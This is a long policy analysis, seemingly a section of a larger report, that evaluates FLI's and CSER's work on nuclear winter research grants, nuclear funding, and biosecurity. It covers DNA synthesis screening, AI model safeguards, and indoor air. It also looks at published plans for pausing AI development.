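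*Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes, citing a reply by Robock and two colleagues, that the simulated explosion took place in the area around a country club in Atlanta. An American suburb holds much less fuel per hectare than central Karachi or Delhi, and without enough fuel there may be no firestorm. That is a serious weakness if the result is meant to apply to South Asia. But it doesn't show that Robock's group has the right figures for Karachi, because nobody has good data on what would burn in a modern city. Past city fires are a poor guide, since building materials and fire safety have changed.

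Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of this split, since there is less reason to build forces for a first strike if even an unanswered one would starve the attacker. He adds that the laboratories don't collaborate with university researchers who have worked on the subject for decades. Ross may well be right about the interests, and he accepts that neither side has been politically neutral, but the modellers' motives are not evidence about how well a city burns.

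The dispute matters much more for a regional war than for the largest one. Suppose only a tenth as much soot reaches the stratosphere as Robock's group assumes. An India–Pakistan war with 100 small warheads would then send up half a million tonnes, far less than in any case the famine study covers. A war between the United States and Russia would still send up 15 million tonnes, close to the case in which 926 million people run out of food. Also cutting the number of warheads to 2,000 would leave about 7 million tonnes, a little more than in the study's smallest case. These figures are rough, because soot doesn't rise in strict proportion to warheads and its effects depend on where it enters the atmosphere. But even someone who believes the sceptics should expect the largest war to put hundreds of millions of people at risk of famine if trade stops.

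The National Academies' review of June 2025 didn't settle the matter. Its committee did no modelling and mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the sequence, in how fires burn and how people would react, and noted that the doubts at each step add up. It asked US agencies to pay for comparisons in which different teams run the same cases through their models. Each side of the dispute had some connection to the review. The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for it, according to the National Academies, and the committee included Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist with an FLI grant.

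The next major assessment will come from the United Nations. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a group of 21 independent scientists due to report in 2027. Their study will be the UN's first of its kind since 1988. Isabelle Williams of NTI says the panel has "an extremely tight budget".

### FLI's ten research grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its nuclear research program in September 2022. It asked for work on the consequences of nuclear war "rather than on mitigation", which ruled out most research on how to feed people afterwards. Outside experts reviewed the proposals and ranked them by expected impact per dollar, and universities could add no more than 15% for overhead. These rules are sensible for a funder with few nuclear specialists on its staff.

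FLI announced awards in May 2023. The ten projects cover nearly every step from targets to famine.

Two of the projects deal with how a nuclear war would be fought. In one, a researcher was to complete a list of military targets in NATO countries, Russia and their allies, and compare the smoke and deaths from attacks on those targets with those from attacks on cities. The researcher would also build a database of how much soot different materials give off. The other project was to produce open-source software for writing war scenarios and a public map showing them.

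Two more projects address the disputed fires. Francesco Pausata of the University of Quebec in Montreal received $450,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Constraining Nuclear War Fire Emissions and their Impacts on the Climate System* (2023). Earlier studies simulated only soot, all released within about a day. Pausata planned to add the organic particles in smoke, which can outweigh soot by more than ten to one in a forest fire, and to follow the plume as it develops. A separate team planned to model how a whole city burns and how high its smoke rises, with a method that would work for any city.

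Two projects were about the atmosphere. James Haywood of the University of Exeter received $272,000 to run the wars through a British climate model and check the earlier results. The Future of Life Institute's *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)* (2023) also describes his plan to simulate as few as ten Hiroshima-sized explosions over eastern Europe. Solomon, of MIT, received $283,857 to study the ozone layer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war* (2023), she wanted to find out how much extra ozone would disappear because modern cities are full of plastics and flame retardants, which release chlorine and bromine when they burn.

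The other four projects were about food and plants. The Future of Life Institute gave Robock's group $500,000 to repeat its famine study with several climate and crop models instead of one of each, and to add shortages of fuel and fertilizer. The group also promised software that nuclear states could use to estimate how many civilians their war plans would kill. Christian Folberth of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria received $462,024 to run a large set of crop models and test how far farmers could adapt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war* (2023). A partner project was to improve crop models that scientists had built to study global warming, which handle frost and waterlogged soil badly. The last was to estimate the damage that ultraviolet light would do to crops and plankton once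 the ozone had gone.

The proposal on frost and flooding should have worried FLI's reviewers because it promised "quantitative evidence for the catastrophic indirect but global effects of nuclear conflict" before the research had begun. The researchers may well have good reasons to expect that result, but a funder that wants to persuade sceptical officials should prefer projects whose results could go either way, such as Haywood's and Pausata's.

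### What the grants have found

Solomon's group found that a regional war with 5 million tonnes of soot would destroy about 40% of the world's ozone within a year. An earlier model without chlorine and bromine had given about 25%. Losses would exceed 80% over the Arctic and reach about 50% over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where much of humanity lives. Hydrochloric acid dissolves readily in smoke particles, and reactions on the particles then turn it into forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. A follow-up paper, *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict* (Yook, Solomon and Stone, 2026), examines how the smoke would alter winter winds in the stratosphere.

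The new figure isn't final. Another group simulated a similar war with only soot and organic smoke and found a loss of about 12%, so estimates depend on the model as well as on the plastics.

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by FLI, estimates how the ozone loss would affect people's health. After the regional war, ultraviolet light would cause 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and about 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. After a war between the United States and Russia, skin cancer deaths would fall, because soot would block sunlight for years before the ozone loss let more ultraviolet light through. The researchers assumed that people wouldn't change their habits.

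This result is useful to a funder because the numbers are small. Even 75,000 deaths over a century is about as many as skin cancer causes worldwide in one year, and the same war could leave 255 million people without food, so skin cancer should be a low priority. Crop damage may matter far more. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which extra ultraviolet light cut grain yields by 12–20%, more than the 7% loss of calories projected in the famine study from cooling after the smallest war. The dose in a field trial may not match the dose after a war, but the finding is a good reason to finish FLI's project on plants.

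Yook and Solomon's simulation starts with all 5 million tonnes of soot already between roughly 9 and 14 kilometres up, and Xu and colleagues rely on simulations of that kind. If the Los Alamos group is right about fires, much less soot would reach that height, and the loss of ozone would presumably be smaller. FLI's published results so far describe what happens after the soot gets there. The projects on fires and smoke would do more to resolve the dispute over how much does.

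### What a small funder can change

Nuclear winter research is cheap, which makes it attractive to an organization whose main work is elsewhere. Open Philanthropy (2017), a large American funder, recommended nearly $3 million over three years for Robock and his colleague Brian Toon. FLI's ten grants came to about $4 million, of which under $300,000 supported a team that raised the estimate of ozone loss by more than half. The same sum would probably not have made such a visible difference in an AI policy campaign.

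Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants in a June 2026 meeting considered the field badly underfunded for the size of the risk. They also felt that climate change and AI now compete with nuclear war for public attention. An AI campaign is part of that competition, so it has some reason to help with nuclear-risk work.

The best next grant would probably pay for both sides of the dispute to simulate the same fires. A university team and a Los Alamos team could agree on three districts, such as an Atlanta suburb, central Moscow and central Karachi, and publish their predictions of how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. The weapons laboratories might refuse, but a funder would learn something from that too. FLI could pay for the work and let the National Academies or a foreign academy run it, because critics could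 say that FLI favored one side. Its 2022 award went to eight people who discovered or publicized nuclear winter, including Robock and Toon.

Better science may still change little. Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, told the National Academies' committee in 2023 that the United States is "science-driven" but other nations aren't. He seemed to fear that the research would restrain America more than its rivals. Governments can also ignore the science. Pugwash says Nordic countries abstained on UN resolutions about the effects of nuclear war, reportedly because they feared that opponents would use the resolutions against NATO's deterrent.

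CSER's nuclear work is mostly advice to governments and comparison with other disasters, but the centre has also tested whether information about nuclear winter changes people's views. In early 2023 Paul Ingram, then a researcher there, surveyed people in Britain and the United States and found that few had heard much about nuclear winter in recent years. Those who first saw a short summary of the science were less willing to support nuclear retaliation. The survey is weak evidence of how a government would behave in a crisis, but it is relevant to FLI's grants, which rest on the hope that such information changes minds. FLI's 2022 grant call invited studies of how evidence affects military doctrine, but none of the ten projects has that as its main subject.

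### Campaigning, and AI in nuclear command

FLI's public nuclear work has been modest. In October 2022 it published an open letter warning that the war in Ukraine could become an all-out nuclear war between NATO and Russia. The award for nuclear winter science two months earlier had a similar purpose. In the *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), Max Tegmark called the public debate "absurdly cavalier about nuclear war risk".

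The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sometimes overstates its claims about nuclear risk. Its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) credits the award winners with having "ultimately convinced Reagan and Gorbachev to end the Cold War nuclear arms race", which ignores the two leaders' other reasons. FLI's nuclear page also states flatly that nuclear winter would destroy a country that launched its full arsenal, even if nobody fired back. Tegmark was more careful in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), where he wrote that there were many uncertainties about how much smoke fires would make and how high it would rise. FLI should acknowledge those uncertainties in its campaigns, because people who catch it exaggerating a better-studied danger may not trust its warnings about AI.

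The Future of Life Institute's AI expertise is most useful on nuclear command, the system of sensors, communications and people through which a state detects an attack and decides whether to launch. The institute opposes putting AI into the control of nuclear weapons. It argues that AI would speed up responses and remove the human hesitation that has helped prevent war, as in Petrov's case.

The argument is strong against letting a machine decide to launch but weaker against using AI in early warning, where better software might recognize a false alarm sooner than a tired officer. But such software could also make officers trust a wrong alarm more, and a human who has three minutes to approve a machine's advice isn't much of a safeguard. FLI's demand would be clearer if it treated the two uses separately. It could ask for a ban on automated launch decisions, and for states to show that any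 AI in early warning gives leaders more time to decide. The Rome assembly's declaration already calls for longer decision times.

Other funders also support work on this subject. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to train people in both AI and nuclear policy. FLI could support similar training without hiring its own nuclear staff.

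### Nuclear money after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation, which once provided nearly half of the money for this field, left it with a last round of grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts these grants at over $30 million between 2020 and 2023, or about $7.5 million a year. The foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* lists two multi-cause organizations, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and NTI, among the groups that received final support because the foundation considered their work critical.

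A group of funders has since tried to fill part of the gap. The Carnegie Corporation of New York leads the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which announced about $10 million in funding in April 2025 and invited proposals that June. Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens are members, and the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined later. The consortium received nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 it chose 12 of them, for a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

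Much of that wasn't new money. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) appeared on the same day and includes about $3 million for eight of the same 12 projects. Together, the two announcements total about $10.7 million, not $13.6 million. Carnegie was already the field's largest private funder. The other members and outside donors contributed about $2.5 million to the round, a third of what MacArthur gave in an average year before it left.

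Most of the 12 projects are about deterrence, crises and talks between governments. Three of them, which received a quarter of the money, deal with nuclear weapons or escalation in space. Only one is mainly about the effects of a war. In that project, the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to build an open model of the full range of consequences. No project is about feeding people after a war.

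A new funder could do a lot of good here without running its own competition. The consortium has reviewed about 490 proposals that it didn't fund, and a donor could ask to see the best of them. Outside funders contributed to 10 of the 12 winning projects, so a donor with $100,000 can join a grant that specialists have already checked. FLI would probably find this easier than running another program like the one in 2022, unless it wanted to pay for something the consortium neglects.

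### Research, resilience or prevention

Research suits a small funder that has good scientific reviewers and can wait a few years. It has failed if it keeps producing papers but doesn't narrow the disagreement. A funder can check this by asking each side now, and again in three years, to estimate the soot from one particular city. If the estimates haven't moved closer and nobody can explain the gap any better, more studies of crops or ozone won't help much. A funder can also check whether the 2027 UN report repeats the National Academies' list of uncertainties. If it does, FLI's projects on fires will have had little effect.

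Resilience means making a catastrophe less deadly, mainly by keeping people fed. Researchers have begun to work out how. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines balanced diets from foods people could still produce with 150 million tonnes of soot in the sky. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for the best mix of hardy crops for New Zealand if all its trade stopped. Such plans would also help after a huge volcanic eruption, so they are useful even if nuclear winter turns out milder than Robock's group expects. Resilience is the most neglected of the three options, because FLI's research program excluded this work and the consortium's first round included none.

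Failure here can be spotted before a disaster. A plan has failed if no ministry is responsible for it, if farmers can't get the seed, or if officials find in an exercise that the food can't reach the cities. Pugwash gives the example of ports that would freeze for the first time and need icebreakers. Ordinary food shortages also test promises to keep trading, because a government that bans exports when wheat gets expensive will almost certainly do so after a nuclear war.

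Prevention could save the most lives, since even a perfect food plan can't save the millions killed in the explosions, but it is also the hardest work to judge. The superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 works out at roughly one every 1,900 years, so another year without one is almost no evidence of whether a grant worked. Funders have to look for smaller changes, such as a new rule against automated launch or missiles taken off high alert. A dialogue that brings the same retired officials together every year, with no change in what their governments do, has probably failed. The consortium gave the mediation group Inter Mediate $440,000 to strengthen crisis channels between nuclear rivals, including India and Pakistan. After the next border clash, its funders could ask whether anyone in Delhi or Islamabad used those channels.

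## Running biosecurity and pandemic work alongside

FLI has paid nuclear scientists to study subjects unrelated to AI, but most of its recent work on biology consists of policy proposals about AI. CSER employs specialists in infectious disease and also studies ordinary outbreaks. Dividing biosecurity into three tasks makes the difference clearer: preventing people from misusing biology, detecting outbreaks early, and withstanding the outbreaks that still happen.

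### Preventing, detecting, withstanding

Much of prevention happens when somebody buys DNA, which laboratories often order from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or report suspicious orders. AI developers similarly restrict information by training models to refuse certain requests and adding filters that check both the question and the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers strengthened these safeguards on some recent models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

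Detection relies on doctors' reports, laboratory tests and, increasingly, sewage, where a pathogen can show up before hospitals notice anything unusual. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* asks British ministers to pay for such monitoring at airports. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about an eleventh of the size.

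Withstanding an outbreak means limiting the harm once it has started. Clean indoor air does this by removing or inactivating airborne germs with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of catching a disease in a shared room is

1 − e^(−k/Q)

where Q is the supply of clean air and k depends on how many infectious people are present, how much virus they breathe out and how long everyone stays. If a meeting carries a 40% chance of infection, doubling the clean air cuts it to about 23%. Nobody needs to know which germ is in the air for this to work. It does nothing against diseases that mosquitoes or dirty water carry, though, and less against infection at very close range.

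Protective equipment, such as good respirators, lets people who can't stay at home, such as nurses and power plant workers, keep working. Vaccines can protect almost everyone, but only after scientists have identified the pathogen. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026) includes a statement from the partners in the 100 Days Mission, who want life-saving tools to reach people within 100 days of the next outbreak. That would be very fast, but an unchecked outbreak that doubled every four days would grow 33-million-fold in 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home. Even so, people would need masks and clean air to slow the spread until a vaccine arrived.

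| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | No help | Slight help, by keeping dangerous material out of unsuitable laboratories | Makes material harder to get and leaves a record |
| Safeguards in AI models | No help | Almost none | Make expert advice harder to get |
| Early detection | Helps | Helps | Helps, and may help investigators find the attacker |
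| Clean indoor air | Helps if the disease is airborne | Same | Same |
| Protective equipment | Helps if people have it in time | Same | Same |
| Fast vaccines | Help once scientists know the pathogen | Same | Same |

### FLI's positions and proposals

On its biotechnology page, the Future of Life Institute warns about laboratory leaks, state weapons programs and the possibility that people could one day print deadly proteins or cells at home. The institute mentions that many people want a ban on gain-of-function research and that many scientists want a moratorium on some kinds of gene editing, but it doesn't clearly call for either itself. This restraint is surprising because the institute does ask for a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence. The page also covers genetic privacy, designer babies and the revival of the woolly mammoth, so it is more a list of concerns than a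 program of work.

FLI's concrete proposals are the eight recommendations in its policy brief for the US government, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024). The brief recommends that the government test general-purpose models for their usefulness in making chemical weapons, restrict the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for systems that could help discover toxins, and keep hazardous information out of training data. Under its other proposals, official guidance on risky research would cover AI, DNA companies would have to check both orders and customers, and developers would register large training runs and face clearer liability for attacks that use their systems. The remaining recommendation is to strengthen biodefence in general through early warning, stockpiles of protective equipment, more resilient supply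 chains and medical countermeasures.

One of the eight recommendations covers detecting and withstanding outbreaks, and it gets a single paragraph with no budget or priorities. The US government has now adopted a version of the requested checks on DNA orders. Chaudhry and Klein also wanted DNA companies to make sure they were corresponding with humans and not AI systems, but that idea is now outdated. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for NTI, describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory. A rule that makes a named person answerable for every order an AI agent places would fit this kind of research better.

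None of FLI's known grants is mainly for pandemic preparedness. The closest is its grant to FAS. FAS also held a roundtable with FLI in Washington in June 2025, which FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes.

### What CSER learned from 28 years of outbreak notices

Charlotte Hammer is an assistant professor for health security at CSER, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) studied the public notices in which the World Health Organization (WHO) reports outbreaks. They merged two existing datasets to get all 3,077 notices from January 1996 to December 2023. They then sorted 78 diseases into seven groups, mostly by how each disease spreads, and fitted statistical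 models to look for trends and seasonal cycles. They also compared the notices before and after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and before and during the Covid pandemic.

The total number of notices showed a yearly cycle but no long-term trend. After SARS, the baseline for airborne diseases rose by about 3.8 notices a month. During Covid, the baseline for all diseases fell by about 3.7 a month, a large drop given that the average over the whole period was 9.2. Notices were also spread very unevenly across regions. WHO's African region had 1,091, while its South-East Asia region, which includes India, had 105.

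These numbers reflect WHO's attention as much as disease. WHO warns on its *Disease Outbreak News (DONs)* page that the notices are not an exhaustive list, and it chooses what to publish partly according to public interest and the need for international help. The drop during Covid may be partly real, because lockdowns also suppressed other infections, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from reduced attention. But anyone who builds an early-warning system on these notices should assume it will work worst during a pandemic, when health officials are busy and a second outbreak could do the most damage.

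This study of a warning system's records is useful, and it is hard to imagine FLI doing similar work. The work is slow and unglamorous, has no connection with AI, and would help with a natural outbreak as much as with an attack. However, the study only examines the records, so someone else has to improve the system.

CSER's teaching is also broad. *Course Content*, an older description of its master's degree, lists biosecurity alongside AI, environmental change, natural catastrophes and nuclear security. The University of Cambridge now requires two core modules, at least four electives of six hours each, and a dissertation that counts for half the mark. Students can specialize in pandemics mainly through the dissertation. The degree should prepare them to compare risks and talk to several kinds of expert, but it does not train epidemiologists.

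### How much does AI help an attacker?

The value of safeguards in AI models depends on how much the models would otherwise help someone make a biological weapon. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at CSER, doubts that instructions alone are enough. In *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, an undated essay for Cambridge's engineering biology centre, she argues that past weapons programs were complex, that designs need repeated real-world testing, and that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. She also asks who would want to cause such harm and why, and suggests that AI could itself change motives by spreading the idea that biological weapons are useful or necessary. She doesn't dismiss the danger, because automation and better AI-assisted training could reduce the skill required. CSER's seminars on the subject have covered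 technical questions, national perspectives and options for international governance.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. They think safety assessments rely too much on the need for tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. This case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the work is different, or about how many amateurs would fail.

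Experiments have produced evidence for both sides. Concern grew after a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots gave students relevant information within an hour. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that later controlled studies found little evidence that general-purpose models helped much more than the internet did. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Teran calls early results from laboratory studies with non-experts mixed. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that their April 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, could meaningfully help users with some technical background but could not substitute for an expert in developing new catastrophic weapons.

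The older reassuring studies tested weaker models than people have now, so they deserve less weight each year. Sundaram's argument is still a good guide to where the checks should go. If practical skill is the main obstacle, places that supply it ready-made, such as contract and automated laboratories, need to know their customers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* similarly recommends that governments focus on how people acquire expertise and put the stages of a weapons project together, instead of regulating each new tool by default. The skill barrier might not last long, however. Experts whom Teran interviewed thought automated cycles of design, testing and retraining could emerge within two to five years and might remove the need for laboratory expertise.

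### Buterin's case against safeguards

In March 2026, Vitalik Buterin criticized both FLI's change of direction and its main approach to biosafety, which he described as putting guards into synthesis machines and AI models so that they refuse to make dangerous things. Bitcoinist quotes him calling this "a very fragile solution". His larger worry was that if the guards keep failing, the people who depend on them will want more control, first by banning open-source AI and then by helping one trusted company to dominate the world. He said such plans "make the rest of the world your enemy".

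Buterin (2023) would rather speed up technologies that protect people, an approach he calls "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* and applies to biology, computer security and information. Such defences have an advantage over safeguards because nobody has to tell good users of an air filter from bad ones, anyone can install one without permission, and a government can share the design with its rivals. Buterin also says that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and deserves unique care, and he reports informal polls in which his followers overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay of a dangerous technology to a monopoly over it.

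His description of FLI is roughly fair, since seven of the eight recommendations in its brief concern some form of control. But he treats two different safeguards as one. For AI models, the slide toward less openness that he fears is plausible. Developers can't recall model weights once they have published them, which is why Chaudhry and Klein want to restrict their release. Most biological AI tools are already open, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and protecting safeguards in them would mean less openness. Screening DNA orders is different because the check happens when somebody buys a physical product. A country can require it and still let everyone download any AI model.

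### Safeguards as one layer

Serious supporters of screening argue that it can stop most attempts when combined with other imperfect barriers, not that it is enough alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening stops 70% of attempts, and that safeguards in AI models and customer checks at contract laboratories each stop half. If the barriers fail independently, only 7.5% of attempts get through all three (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the same capable people get past every barrier, as many as 30% get through. Buterin's objection is strongest for skilled and well-funded attackers, against whom the barriers probably fail together, and weakest for impulsive or poorly trained ones.

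Safeguards also have some advantages over defences. Screening can flag a suspicious order to the police before anyone gets hurt, whereas filters and vaccines only help once the pathogen is spreading. Screening also costs little compared with refitting millions of buildings. But a defence that halved the deaths from every outbreak would help against natural diseases as well as anything that got past the safeguards. A government can sensibly want both, so the argument is about which should get additional funding first.

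*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a funder that works only on biosecurity. By 2030, Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers of DNA and DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep access cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and to make it hard for attackers to find out which suppliers are lax. Advances in biotechnology and AI agents have made current screening less adequate on its own, and Sentinel is funding improvements. It is also starting a program on other checkpoints, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens, and looking for ways to pass warnings to the police. Sentinel says it would give screening a lower priority if the technology advanced too far, which grants part of Buterin's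 point but does not accept his conclusion.

### The law on screening

Companies began to screen DNA orders long before chatbots existed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

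The new policy is much tougher. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

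The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president could also revise the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would create a legal duty. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in February 2026, and Teran calls it the first serious bipartisan legislation of its kind.

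Other countries are further behind or moving at different speeds. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, but Sentinel's goal of 80% by 2030 still looks ambitious. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives one reason for optimism: foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American rules. It also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

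Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually wide political support. An open letter called for it in June 2026. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter, lists among the signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make DNA. Three weeks later, US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter to the White House, including its warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode".

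### What a multi-cause organization adds to the specialists

NTI published its analysis of the new American policy a week after the White House released the policy. Two senior members of NTI's biological staff wrote the analysis and urged Congress to merge the two bills, cover every supplier whoever the customer is, have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year, and review those rules every two years. NTI also has a standing initiative on biotechnology oversight and publishes regular reviews of AI and biology. FLI asks for checks on orders and customers in one paragraph of its 2024 brief. A donor who wants better DNA rules should give to NTI or Sentinel.

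FLI isn't well placed to bring the two industries together either. The June letter needed AI executives' signatures, which an organization that campaigns against their companies would have had trouble getting. FLI is more useful on questions those executives would rather avoid. For instance, it could press for laws that require safeguards in AI models and let outsiders test them. Teran found that the field produces many evaluations but hasn't decided what level of risk is acceptable, so nobody knows which result should stop a release. FLI already argues about such limits for superintelligence and could propose one for biology.

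FLI could also pay for work that specialists have identified but not staffed. Sentinel says that, as far as it can tell, no one works full-time on securing laboratory machines that make DNA. One salary would be a small sum for FLI, and Sentinel could choose and supervise the person.

CSER's contribution is different because its researchers can compare pandemics with other disasters and have no campaign to defend. This helps both its study of outbreak notices and its skepticism about descriptions of AI as magical. But CSER would need many more health researchers to match a specialist institute.

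### Work that would matter without AI

Screening DNA, watching for outbreaks and cleaning indoor air would all make sense even if AI had never been invented, unlike safeguards in AI models. A project can also use AI to address threats that don't come from AI. The Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) describes an American competition with up to $999,990 in prizes for AI that can spot biological threats in environmental data, and such a tool would be just as useful against a natural virus.

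People who care mainly about extinction have some reason to concentrate on AI and engineered pandemics. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over a century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. For pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 1% chance of a natural one by 2100 and 0.8% for an engineered one. More than half of the risk they expected would therefore remain even if safeguards in machines and models stopped every engineered pandemic. Clean air and early detection help whether the concern is extinction or smaller catastrophes, which makes them the safer choice for a donor who is unsure how much AI will matter.

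Several signs suggest that this broader work gets too little attention. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, observed that recent news and policy discussion had focused on threats that AI enables, although pathogens can already cause great harm without it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that the United States had made only limited progress against biological catastrophes since Covid. Ebola was still spreading in central Africa in September 2026, but the latest items on FLI's biotechnology page that are mainly about natural or accidental outbreaks are a collection of expert views on Covid from April 2020 and the award for smallpox eradication later that year.

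None of this proves that the next dollar would do more good there. Governments already spend far more on public health than any charity could, and the British government's 2023 strategy covers biological risks "no matter how these occur". A small funder would do best to look for experiments that governments haven't yet run. It could put good filters in half of a city's care homes and compare their infection rates with the other half's over a winter or two. The trial would measure influenza and colds, so the funder wouldn't have to wait for a pandemic to find out whether the filters worked.

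## Preparing for a long AI delay

An organization that asks for a long halt to AI development should know what it would do during one. Campaigners and researchers have published at least six plans for stopping or slowing AI. The most detailed ones explain how governments could find and inspect AI chips, but give little space to nuclear war and pandemics, which would still threaten people during a halt.

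### What the published plans contain

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published three weeks after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, makes seven recommendations to governments: outside audits of powerful AI systems, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaks of AI models, more money for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. FLI admitted that governments might not finish all this in six months. The paper mentions biological weapons as something AI might help people make and as a technology that states have banned, but it does not discuss nuclear war or pandemics during the pause. Six months add very little exposure to those risks, so the omission is reasonable, but it would be serious in a plan for the moratorium of at least 15 years that FLI has wanted since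 2024.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) argues that humanity should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. People could later decide to go further, given "strong safety guarantees" and "a meaningful global dialogue". Until then, companies would build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which people can reliably control. One example is a system made of several parts, none close to AGI, whose joint work people can monitor.

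FLI developed these ideas in May 2026 in Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path*. Donline (2026), a blog whose owner signed the Pro-Human Declaration, carries what appears to be FLI's launch text. It promises incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents, checks that get stricter as AI gets more capable, limits on computing power to block superintelligence, and a fuller account of Tool AI. The text doesn't specify how long the limits would last and mentions neither nuclear war nor pandemics. FLI's *What does global governance of AI look like?* then announced an "AI Treaty Builder" that lets visitors assemble an international agreement from parts. FLI could easily add a part on what governments should do about other dangers while the agreement is in force.

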